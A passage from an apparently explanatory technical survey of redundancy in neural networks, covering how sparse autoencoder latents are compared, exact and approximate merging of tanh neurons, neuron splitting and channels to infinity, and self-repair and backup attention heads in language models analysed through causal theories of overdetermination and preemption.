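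These percentages depend on the strength of a penalty that favours spreading each latent's weight over many partners. The penalty makes the plan unique and the statistics easier, but it also blurs the matches. At the penalty strength used for the energy figures, comparing an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M with itself left only 28% or 29% of the weight on the same latent, instead of the 100% a perfect comparison would leave. For the other two models, the figure was 73% to 81%. Some of the measured cost therefore comes from the penalty, not from differences between the SAEs.

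In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) use optimal transport differently, to compare latents in different layers. Decoder similarity is unreliable across layers because each layer has its own arrangement of directions. They describe each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, represent those tokens by the network's activations in one common layer, and compute the cost of moving one latent's set of tokens onto the other's. Two latents that share no tokens can still be close on this measure if the network's activations on their tokens are similar, whereas activation similarity would give the pair a score of 0.

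When Cao and colleagues matched latents between layers 12 and 13 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, a language model rated 59% of their matches as similar, compared with 20% of matches made by decoder cosine similarity. But when they substituted the matched latents into the network, the two methods gave almost the same prediction loss (2.7478 and 2.7477). The methods differed substantially only in how another model described the latents, and such descriptions have their own problems as evidence.

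### Comparing explanations

One test compares descriptions of the two latents in ordinary language. A language model reads the passages on which each latent is most active and writes a short explanation, such as "phrases about future events". Researchers then measure how similar the two explanations are. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should learn the same features on every training run, used GPT-4.1 to rate this similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with similar vectors often had nearly identical explanations and high ratings, while pairs with dissimilar vectors typically had low ratings.

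The relation is looser across a wide range of SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compared decoder similarity with the similarity of explanations for 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs and found a rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. This supports using decoder similarity as a rough guide to meaning, but many pairs must go against the trend.

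Matching explanations are weak evidence that two latents are the same feature, because explanations are often wrong or too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose published label was about instructions for web development, but text written to fit that label didn't activate the latent at all. A better explanation was the programming language Dart and some of its specific objects. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. If a second latent did respond to third-person singular verbs, its explanation would match that wrong label even though the two latents respond to different things.

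Broad labels also hide differences between latents on the same subject. Cao and colleagues looked at latents that are active on sums such as "5 + 3 =". One might be active only when the first number is 5 and another only for a different pattern of digits, but "addition" describes both. The researchers could tell such latents apart by plotting their activations for all 100 sums of two single digits, which is a form of activation similarity and needs no labels.

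*SAGE* (2025) adds that explanations written in a single pass often miss some of the patterns when a latent responds to several distinct ones. A latent for both chess and baking, for example, might get the label "chess" and then match a latent that responds only to chess. Explanation-quality scores don't solve this, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that they vary mostly with how researchers set up the pipeline. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports latents that have high-scoring explanations but appear in only one SAE, so a good explanation doesn't imply that a latent has a counterpart.

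Explanations are still useful for finding candidates among thousands of latents. But they mostly describe when a latent is active, so two latents can have accurate, identical explanations and still affect the output differently.

### What each test can establish

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examines a pair of latents for which the tests give different results. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity is 0.74, but in a sample of text where the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, they were active together only 7 times. If all those activations had been equally strong, their activation similarity would be about 0.05, and with a constant J, their linearised causal similarity could be no higher.

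The researchers then added each direction to the network's activations at positions where neither latent was active. The two additions changed the output in nearly the same way (cosine similarity 0.94). This is consistent with a causal similarity near zero, because causal similarity compares the latents' effects on the inputs where each is normally active, while the experiment compared the effects of their directions on the same new inputs. The latents have similar effects on different inputs, as the pieces of a split feature would. But they could also be two separate features, "definite article" and "possessive", that happen to affect the next word in the same way. The experiment used only one family of prompts, which isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

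Decoder similarity can show that two latents write along the same direction, which matters for steering a model by adding that direction. It doesn't show when the latents are active or, unless their directions match exactly, whether those directions affect later layers in the same way.

Activation similarity can show that one latent could replace another in a monitor that only has to detect when something is present, at least on the kind of text used in the test. In the TinyStories-1M experiment, the same SAEs disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Latents with a high similarity score may still have different effects, since two properties can occur together.

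Causal similarity is the most relevant score for someone who wants to delete a concept, because it compares the effects of deleting each latent. The score depends on which output is measured, so two latents with the same effect on the next token might have different effects later in the text. A low score doesn't prove that two latents represent different features, because the pieces of one split latent score zero with each other.

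A high score on any one of these tests is not enough to establish strict duplication. If two latents have the same direction and equal, not just proportional, activations on every input considered, removing either has the same effect on every output. Even then, the duplicate may exist only in the dictionary and not in the network.

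## Identical neurons and when they can be merged exactly

For SAE latents, no single score settles whether one latent could replace two. For the neurons of one simple kind of network, there is a complete answer. The network has a single layer of neurons between its input and its output (a hidden layer), and every neuron uses the activation function tanh. With one input x and one output, it computes

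f(x) = d + a₁tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕtanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Neuron i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and the output has bias d. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. It is odd, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

### Four kinds of redundant neuron

In 1992 the mathematician H. J. Sussmann proved that a smaller network can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, pairs each condition with an operation that removes one neuron and leaves the function unchanged:

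| Condition | Operation |
|---|---|
| A neuron has outgoing weight 0 | Delete it, since it contributes nothing |
| A neuron has incoming weight 0 | Add its constant contribution, a × tanh(c), to the output bias and delete it |
| Two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias | Keep one and give it the sum of the outgoing weights |
| Two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases | Keep one and give it its own outgoing weight minus the other's |

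Take a network with three neurons:

2tanh(3x + 1) + 5tanh(3x + 1) − 4tanh(−3x − 1)

The first two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so they merge into 7tanh(3x + 1). The third has the same incoming weight and bias with their signs flipped. Because tanh is odd, −4tanh(−3x − 1) equals 4tanh(3x + 1), so the whole network equals 11tanh(3x + 1) for every x.

The neurons in this example differ in their outgoing weights, which are 2, 5 and −4. Two neurons can merge whenever the output of one is a fixed multiple of the other's, even if that multiple is −1.

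The surprising "only if" half of Sussmann's theorem rules out any other reduction, such as replacing three different neurons with two new ones. A network that meets none of the four conditions is irreducible, and any other irreducible network that computes the same function has the same neurons, up to their order and a change of sign. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that if two networks agree on some interval of inputs, however short, the smoothness of tanh forces them to agree on all inputs. Agreement on a short interval is therefore enough in this setting to establish that two irreducible networks have the same neurons, although the theorem requires a whole interval rather than a list of test inputs.

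### Compression and rank

Farrugia-Roberts turns the four operations into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network. To see all of its stages at work, add three more neurons to the example:

2tanh(3x + 1) + 5tanh(3x + 1) − 4tanh(−3x − 1) + 6tanh(0x + 0.5) + 3tanh(x) + 3tanh(−x)

1. Remove every neuron with incoming weight 0 and add its contribution to the output bias. Here that is 6tanh(0.5) ≈ 2.77.
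2. Wherever an incoming weight is negative, reverse the signs of all three of that neuron's numbers, which doesn't affect its contribution. Then group the neurons that have the same incoming weight and bias, and add up the outgoing weights in each group. One group has incoming weight 3, bias 1 and a total of 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. The other has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and a total of 3 − 3 = 0.
3. Remove every group whose total is 0.

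This leaves 11tanh(3x + 1) + 2.77. The check for zeros has to come last because 3tanh(x) and 3tanh(−x) each contribute to the output and cancel only when added together.

The rank of a network is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute its function. The six-neuron network here has rank 1. The algorithm always finds the rank, because the network it returns meets none of Sussmann's conditions and so can't shrink further. It is also fast, since the slowest step is sorting the neurons.

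Exact matches are rare. For weights drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of the four conditions holds is zero. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts cites a finding by Casper and colleagues that trained networks contain many units with weak or correlated outputs, which can be removed without much loss of performance. But these are mostly near-duplicates, and the algorithm above does not merge two units whose incoming weights are 3 and 3.001.

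### Near-duplicates

One extension is to allow small changes to the weights before compressing. Farrugia-Roberts defines a network's proximate rank, for a tolerance ε, as the lowest rank of any network reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε.

A greedy version of the algorithm gives an upper bound on this number. It first removes neurons whose incoming weight is within ε of 0. It then goes through the remaining neurons in order, adding each one to an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are within ε of those of the group's first neuron, and starting a new group otherwise. Finally, it drops groups whose total outgoing weight is close enough to 0.

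The bound can be too high. Suppose three neurons have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and ε is 0.1. Taking them in that order, the algorithm groups 1.0 with 1.1, leaves out 1.2 because it is too far from 1.0, and reports two neurons. But changing all three incoming weights to 1.1 is within the tolerance and leaves one neuron. The algorithm would have found this if it had started with the neuron at 1.1. Grouping directions by a threshold on cosine similarity has the same weakness.

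With three neurons, one can simply try every grouping. For large networks there is probably no efficient method that always succeeds, because Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most some number r is NP-complete. In other words, a computer can quickly check a proposed grouping, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. The proof has three steps:

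1. With one input, each neuron corresponds to a point in a plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. Changing both numbers by at most ε moves the point within a square with sides of 2ε. A group of neurons can become identical exactly when one square of that size covers all their points.
2. Deciding whether r such squares can cover a given set of points is NP-complete. Farrugia-Roberts shows this by translating logical formulas into sets of points that trace out a circuit. A small enough cover exists exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true.
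3. Every covering problem translates into a network. Shift the points until all coordinates are at least 2ε, use them as incoming weights and biases, and make every outgoing weight 2ε. No permitted change can then bring an incoming weight to 0, make two neurons opposite, or cancel the outgoing weights of a group. The only way to save neurons is to merge those with nearby points, so a fast method for bounding the proximate rank would also solve the covering problem.

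This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses networks built to be difficult. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also hard in the worst case, though a simple algorithm often works well in practice. The greedy bound is also useful, because a low value guarantees that a low-rank network is nearby. A high value is much less informative, partly because two networks with very different weights can compute similar functions.

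### Splitting a neuron

Neuron splitting is the reverse of merging. It replaces a neuron with outgoing weight a by two copies with the same incoming weights and bias, and with outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. These add up to a for any number γ, so the network's function stays the same. For example, the neuron 11tanh(3x + 1) could become two neurons with outgoing weights 2 and 9, or 20 and −9. As γ varies, the network's weights trace a straight line in weight space.

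With a spare neuron, we can move another neuron from one index to another without changing the output at any point. Suppose neuron 812's weights and bias are all 0. We can gradually change its incoming weight and bias to match those of neuron 407, which has no effect while 812's outgoing weight is 0. We can then gradually transfer the outgoing weight from 407 to 812, and finally bring 407's incoming weight and bias to 0. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses moves like these to show that when a network has a redundant neuron, such paths connect all equivalent settings of its weights. If at least half of the neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings. Without redundant neurons, the equivalent settings are isolated points.

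Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analyzed how splitting neurons affects training. Training moves the weights down the slope of the loss, which here is the network's error. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the slope is zero in every direction. It may be a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle, where some small changes raise the loss and others lower it.

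If a small network is at a critical point, then every point on the line created by splitting one of its neurons is a critical point of the larger network. Splitting doesn't change the network's errors, so the slope for each copy's outgoing weight is still zero. The slope for each copy's incoming weights is the old slope multiplied by γ or 1 − γ, so it is also zero.

Whether training can come to rest on this line depends on what happens when the incoming weights of the two copies move apart. Suppose they do so while their average, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, stays fixed. The loss then changes in proportion to γ(1 − γ) times a curvature, which may differ from one direction to another. When the original point is a local minimum of the ordinary, bowl-shaped kind, there are three main cases:

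- If the curvature is positive in every direction, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles.
- If the curvature is negative in every direction, the local minima are the points with γ below 0 or above 1, where the copies have outgoing weights of opposite signs.
- If the curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others, the whole line consists of saddles.

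For this reason, later papers call it a saddle line. A network can eventually escape even a stretch of local minima. Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three hidden neurons near such a stretch and updated it after every example. The loss barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. They attribute this to random drift along the flat stretch until the network reaches a saddle, where the loss can fall further.

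Some small networks end training with exact duplicates. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained networks of one to five hidden neurons, with two inputs and no biases, from many random starting points. Between 10% and 30% of runs converged to networks with duplicated neurons. Networks of different sizes often reached exactly the same loss, because they computed the same function.

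Adding biases to the neurons eliminated almost all of these cases. A bias adds another direction in which two copies can move apart, so the curvature is less likely to have the same sign in every direction. In networks with several layers or several outputs, duplicates can be stable only if a certain matrix is also exactly zero, so stable duplicates should be even rarer.

### Channels to infinity

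Martinelli and colleagues' main finding concerns pairs of neurons that are nearly, but not exactly, identical. They trained 4,420 networks with biases, and a substantial share ended up in what they call channels to infinity. In a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in magnitude, one positive and one negative. The loss keeps falling very slowly as this happens.

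A pair partway along such a channel might compute

g(x) = 50tanh(1.01x) − 50tanh(0.99x)

The difference between two nearby values of a function is roughly the gap between the inputs times the slope. The gap here is 0.02x, and the slope of tanh at x is sech²(x), which equals 1 − tanh²(x). This gives

g(x) ≈ 50 × 0.02x × sech²(x) = x sech²(x)

For positive x, this function rises to a peak of about 0.45 near x = 0.77 and then falls towards 0. At the peak, one neuron contributes about 32.62 and the other about −32.17. No single tanh neuron can compute this function, because its output either always rises or always falls as x increases.

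Suppose we treat the incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99 as equal and merge the pair into one neuron with incoming weight 1. Its outgoing weight is 50 − 50 = 0, so the merged neuron contributes nothing and the function g is lost.

The merge fails because of the outgoing weights, even though the two neurons are nearly identical by the usual measures of similarity. Their incoming weights have a cosine similarity of 1, and their activation similarity is above 0.9999 on any set of inputs. With outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the same two neurons add up to almost exactly tanh(x), and merging them causes an error of less than 0.0001.

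Proximate rank has the same problem. A tolerance of 0.01 lets both incoming weights of g move to 1, so its proximate rank is 0. Farrugia-Roberts argues that a network close to a compressible one is approximately compressible, because similar weights compute similar functions. This is true for a small enough tolerance, but how small depends on the outgoing weights. For instance, 5,000tanh(1.0001x) − 5,000tanh(0.9999x) is almost the same function as g, but moving each incoming weight by only 0.0001 can turn it into zero. No fixed tolerance on the incoming weights is therefore enough to justify a merge.

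For a general pair of neurons i and j with activation function σ, Martinelli and colleagues give the limit at the end of a channel as

aᵢσ(wᵢ · x) + aⱼσ(wⱼ · x) → cσ(w · x) + (v · x)σ′(w · x)

Here w is the incoming weight vector that both neurons approach, c is the sum of their outgoing weights, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input, v · x, by a gate that also depends on the input. In the example, c is 0, v and w are 1, and the gate is sech²(x). Two such similar neurons can be useful because together they act as a different kind of component.

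A theorem by Bioli and colleagues helps to explain why the weights grow without limit. If a sequence of tanh networks approaches a function that an irreducible network of the same size can compute, the networks' weights stay bounded. The weights can grow without limit only when the sequence approaches some other function, such as x sech²(x), which tanh networks can approach but never compute exactly.

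In practice, training stops partway because the loss becomes increasingly steep across the channel and an optimiser with a fixed step size gets stuck. The finished network has large but finite weights and appears to be in an ordinary flat minimum. Its loss is typically no worse than at ordinary minima. In one example with two neurons, the best possible fit lay at the end of a channel.

### Beyond small networks

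The first three of Sussmann's conditions don't depend on tanh, and as Farrugia-Roberts notes, they apply to any ordinary layer of neurons inside a larger network. If two neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptron had identical incoming weights and biases, they could be merged exactly. But the guarantee that nothing else can merge doesn't carry over. With ReLU, for example, a neuron with incoming weights (2, 4) always has twice the output of one with weights (1, 2) if neither has a bias, so these can merge as well. Interactions between layers may allow further reductions, and nobody has a full list of them.

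The fourth condition can fail outright. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) works out the sum of two GELU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x erf(x/√2)

Erf is another S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the sum is close to |x| when x is far from 0. For example, it is about 2.99 at both 3 and −3. The tanh rule would give the merged neuron an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0 and delete it.

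*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends Fukumizu and Amari's analysis to any number of copies, for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a smooth activation function. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the split network is at a local minimum only when every copy has a positive share of the original outgoing weight. If the curvature is negative in every direction, exactly one share must be positive and all the others negative. Splitting a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles. For these networks, the results suggest that duplicating neurons usually opens up ways to lower the loss, and that the copies stop being identical as the loss falls.

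Extra width also makes training less likely to get stuck at duplicated neurons. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes work on student networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. As the student gets wider, families of perfect solutions multiply faster than families of critical points that come from duplicated neurons. Perfect solutions are in the majority once the student has about 1.5 times as many hidden neurons as the teacher.

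It is less clear how common channels are in large models. Martinelli and colleagues found them in every layer of networks with three hidden layers, sometimes in several layers at once. They also expected to find channels in the multilayer perceptrons of transformers, but had not yet measured how often they occur there.

This matters for methods that compress networks by merging similar neurons. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons if their activations on a batch of test inputs are similar enough and they are active on nearly the same inputs. Neither criterion involves the outgoing weights, so a pair like the one in g could meet both. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) compares what each neuron contributes to the next layer, including the effect of its outgoing weights. That comparison is more relevant, but the most direct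 check is to compare the pair's combined output before and after the merge.

Components with similar functions do not necessarily have similar weights. *No Free Swap* (2026) tested a 24-layer transformer in which layers 4 and 5 were the most interchangeable pair. Substituting one for the other changed the model's predictions only slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.036, where 0 means no change. Replacing both layers with the average of their weights raised the divergence to 1.85, about 51 times as much. The two layers do nearly the same job with very different weights, and the average of those weights does neither layer's job. *No Free Swap* therefore recommends removing one of two such layers rather than averaging them.

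## Redundant copies and backup components

Two neurons can be merged exactly only if one's output is a fixed multiple of the other's. Much of the redundancy in trained networks is looser. A hundred neurons may carry the same information as another hundred without any two of them matching, and an attention head may start doing part of what another head did only after an experimenter removes that head.

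### Clones in wide layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, tested how much of a wide layer an image classifier needs. They kept a random "chunk" of the neurons in a trained network's last hidden layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random chunks of each size. They tested a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and convolutional networks (Wide-ResNet-28 and DenseNet40) that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets.

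Above a certain size, a chunk behaved like a slightly noisy copy of the whole layer. Doimo and colleagues call such a chunk a clone, and it has three signatures:

1. The chunk alone classifies the training images with almost no errors. This took about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.
2. A linear map from the chunk's activations rebuilds the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly. R², the share of the variance that the map accounts for, is close to 1.
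3. The small errors of that map are uncorrelated across neurons, like independent noise. Smaller chunks leave correlated errors, because they miss whole features.

On these figures, a final layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10 holds about five clones. Extra clones reduce error much as repeated measurements do. The error in the average of n independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the test error of the chunks fell towards a floor at the same rate, so four times as many neurons halved the distance to the floor. Removing a clone leaves every feature in place but raises the test error slightly, because there is less averaging, so a clone is not a strict duplicate.

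Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and reached zero error on its training images. None formed when Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network. They also found none in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its last layer could not be reconstructed from the other half.

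Large language models do not normally fit their training text perfectly, so these results give little reason to expect full clones in them. There is evidence of a weaker effect in other pretrained models. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) cites work from 2023 on "diffuse redundancy", in which a random subset of a middle layer's neurons does nearly as well on a new task as the whole layer. In the paper's own experiments with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, performance peaked at an intermediate level of redundancy. However, the paper counts any statistical dependence between units as redundancy, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that any unit is unnecessary.

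### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up for part of the damage when an experimenter ablates an earlier one. The earlier example about John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small. The paper calls the heads that normally copy the name "name movers" and the heads that take over "backup name movers".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate for missing name movers. The intact model favours the correct name over the other one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

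Self-repair is the difference between a head's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's output adds to the logit of the correct token, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the experimenter removes the head and lets later components respond. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

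In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared these numbers for whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random components during training, so self-repair does not require it. Dropout had been one early explanation for backup heads.

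These experiments used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original effect on another.

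### Repair without a spare copy

Some self-repair happens without any component taking over the lost function, so self-repair does not by itself show that a network holds a second copy.

One cause is normalisation. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that with all other components held fixed,

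change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

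Another cause is that some components partly cancel the output of others in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of it, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

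Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on a matched statement of the opposite kind. At each step, they measured how much a later component supported the correct answer. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat until some threshold and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

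E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. With own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight.

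Of the 81 downstream directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths not used in the fit, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. But the researchers had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, and they studied one task at one token position. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the law, all as counterweights. The law does not explain the other three.

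This account is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, because a line with a negative slope can start above zero, and their backup heads as a group already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model. If a head follows such a line, "backup" describes what the experimenter sees rather than a special mode of operation.

Components often oppose each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it less, roughly in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead. GPT-2 does not show this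 pattern, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these sources of repair on the same name task. They ablate the heads that retrieve the correct name, and split the difference between the lost direct contribution and the actual fall in the margin:

repair = release of suppression + backup response + normalisation

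The first term, release, comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit and do so less after the removal. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and neurons. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 was release and 0.51 was backup response. The 0.51 may not all come from components that took over the removed heads' function, since it can include neurons that lowered the name's logit less than before.

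Among six Pythia models trained on the same data, larger models showed less repair. For a loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. The 12-billion-parameter model had less suppression to release (0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model), and its other heads responded less.

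Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, OPT, but only on this task. Size cannot be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure came from a model with 7 billion parameters, though they studied whole layers and factual prompts. Still, the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a poor guide to how much redundancy a current large model has.

### Overdetermination and preemption

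An ablation experiment relies on a counterfactual test of causation, under which A caused an effect if the effect would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when a cause is redundant. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to interpretability, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle.

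If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If either throw had been missing, the other would still have broken the bottle, so the test implies that neither was a cause. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, the case is one of preemption. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without hers, so the test fails again.

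Two small circuits show both problems. In each, components A and B output 1 when active, and ablating a component sets its output to 0. In the first, both components are active and the circuit outputs max(A, B). In the second, B is active only when A outputs 0, and the circuit outputs A + B.

| Intervention | max(A, B) | B acts only if A is silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
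| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original activity | 1 | 0 |

Ablating one component at a time reveals no effect on the output in either circuit. Joint ablation, which removes several components at once, shows that the output depends on the pair.

Mueller states that ordinary ablation finds the active component in a case of preemption and misses only the backup. This is true when the backup is imperfect: if B could reach only 0.8, removing A would lower the output by 0.2. In this example, however, the backup is perfect, so removing A does not change the output and the experimenter misses both components.

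### Repairing the counterfactual test

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that A causes an effect if a chain of dependences links them, even when the effect does not depend on A directly. This account correctly counts A, and not B, as a cause of the output in the second circuit. B is already silent while A's signal is on its way to the output, so if the signal vanished then, the output would be 0. The output therefore depends on the signal, and the signal depends on A. No such chain links B to the output, because B was never active.

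The chain does not help with max(A, B), because removing A's signal at any point leaves B's in place. It also fails for preemption with the rocks, because Billy's rock would still be on its way if Suzy's vanished in flight. Lewis later proposed that a cause is something that influences whether, when or how the effect happens. In the max(A, B) circuit, raising A from 1 to 2 raises the output to 2, so A has influence even though removing it does not change the output.

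Another drawback of Lewis's chains is that they make causation transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects such failures of transitivity to be common in neural networks, where one neuron can strongly affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output.

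Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approach the problem by holding other parts of the system fixed. In Halpern's later version of their definition, A is a cause of an effect under three conditions:

1. A and the effect both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if they kept the values they actually had, changing A would have prevented the effect.
3. No smaller part of A would meet the second condition.

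The last row of the table applies this test. In the second circuit, B was silent. Holding it silent and removing A gives 0, so A is the cause and B is not. In the first circuit, B was at 1, and removing A while holding B there does not change the output. Only changing both prevents the output, so the pair is the cause and each component is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier version also allows components to be held at some values that did not occur, such as B = 0, so under that version A and B are each causes.

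Interpretability researchers already run tests of this form. They measure a head's direct effect by removing it while keeping all other components at their original values. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57 logits. This supports the view that the name movers cause the answer in the intact model, and that the backups' response preserves much of the margin after ablation.

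Mueller treats backup heads as examples of preemption, but noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so removing one of two causes makes at least a small difference. If that difference falls below the cutoff researchers use to decide which components matter, they discard both.

### Searching for backups

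The number of joint ablations needed grows quickly as more components are ablated together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. In the first toy circuit, if both components start at 0, setting either one to 1 turns the output on, so both can be found without joint ablation.

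The search is easier when researchers already know the main component. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of heads and measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. In the toy circuits, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone, so B scores 1, while a component that does nothing scores 0. They prove that no score based only on a component's activation, derivative and single ablation in the intact model can always distinguish B from a component that does nothing.

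On the name task, their method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just responding to damage. On other mechanisms, its scores tended to agree with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The evidence that the method finds backups is therefore much stronger for this circuit than for others.

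### Redundancy and degeneracy

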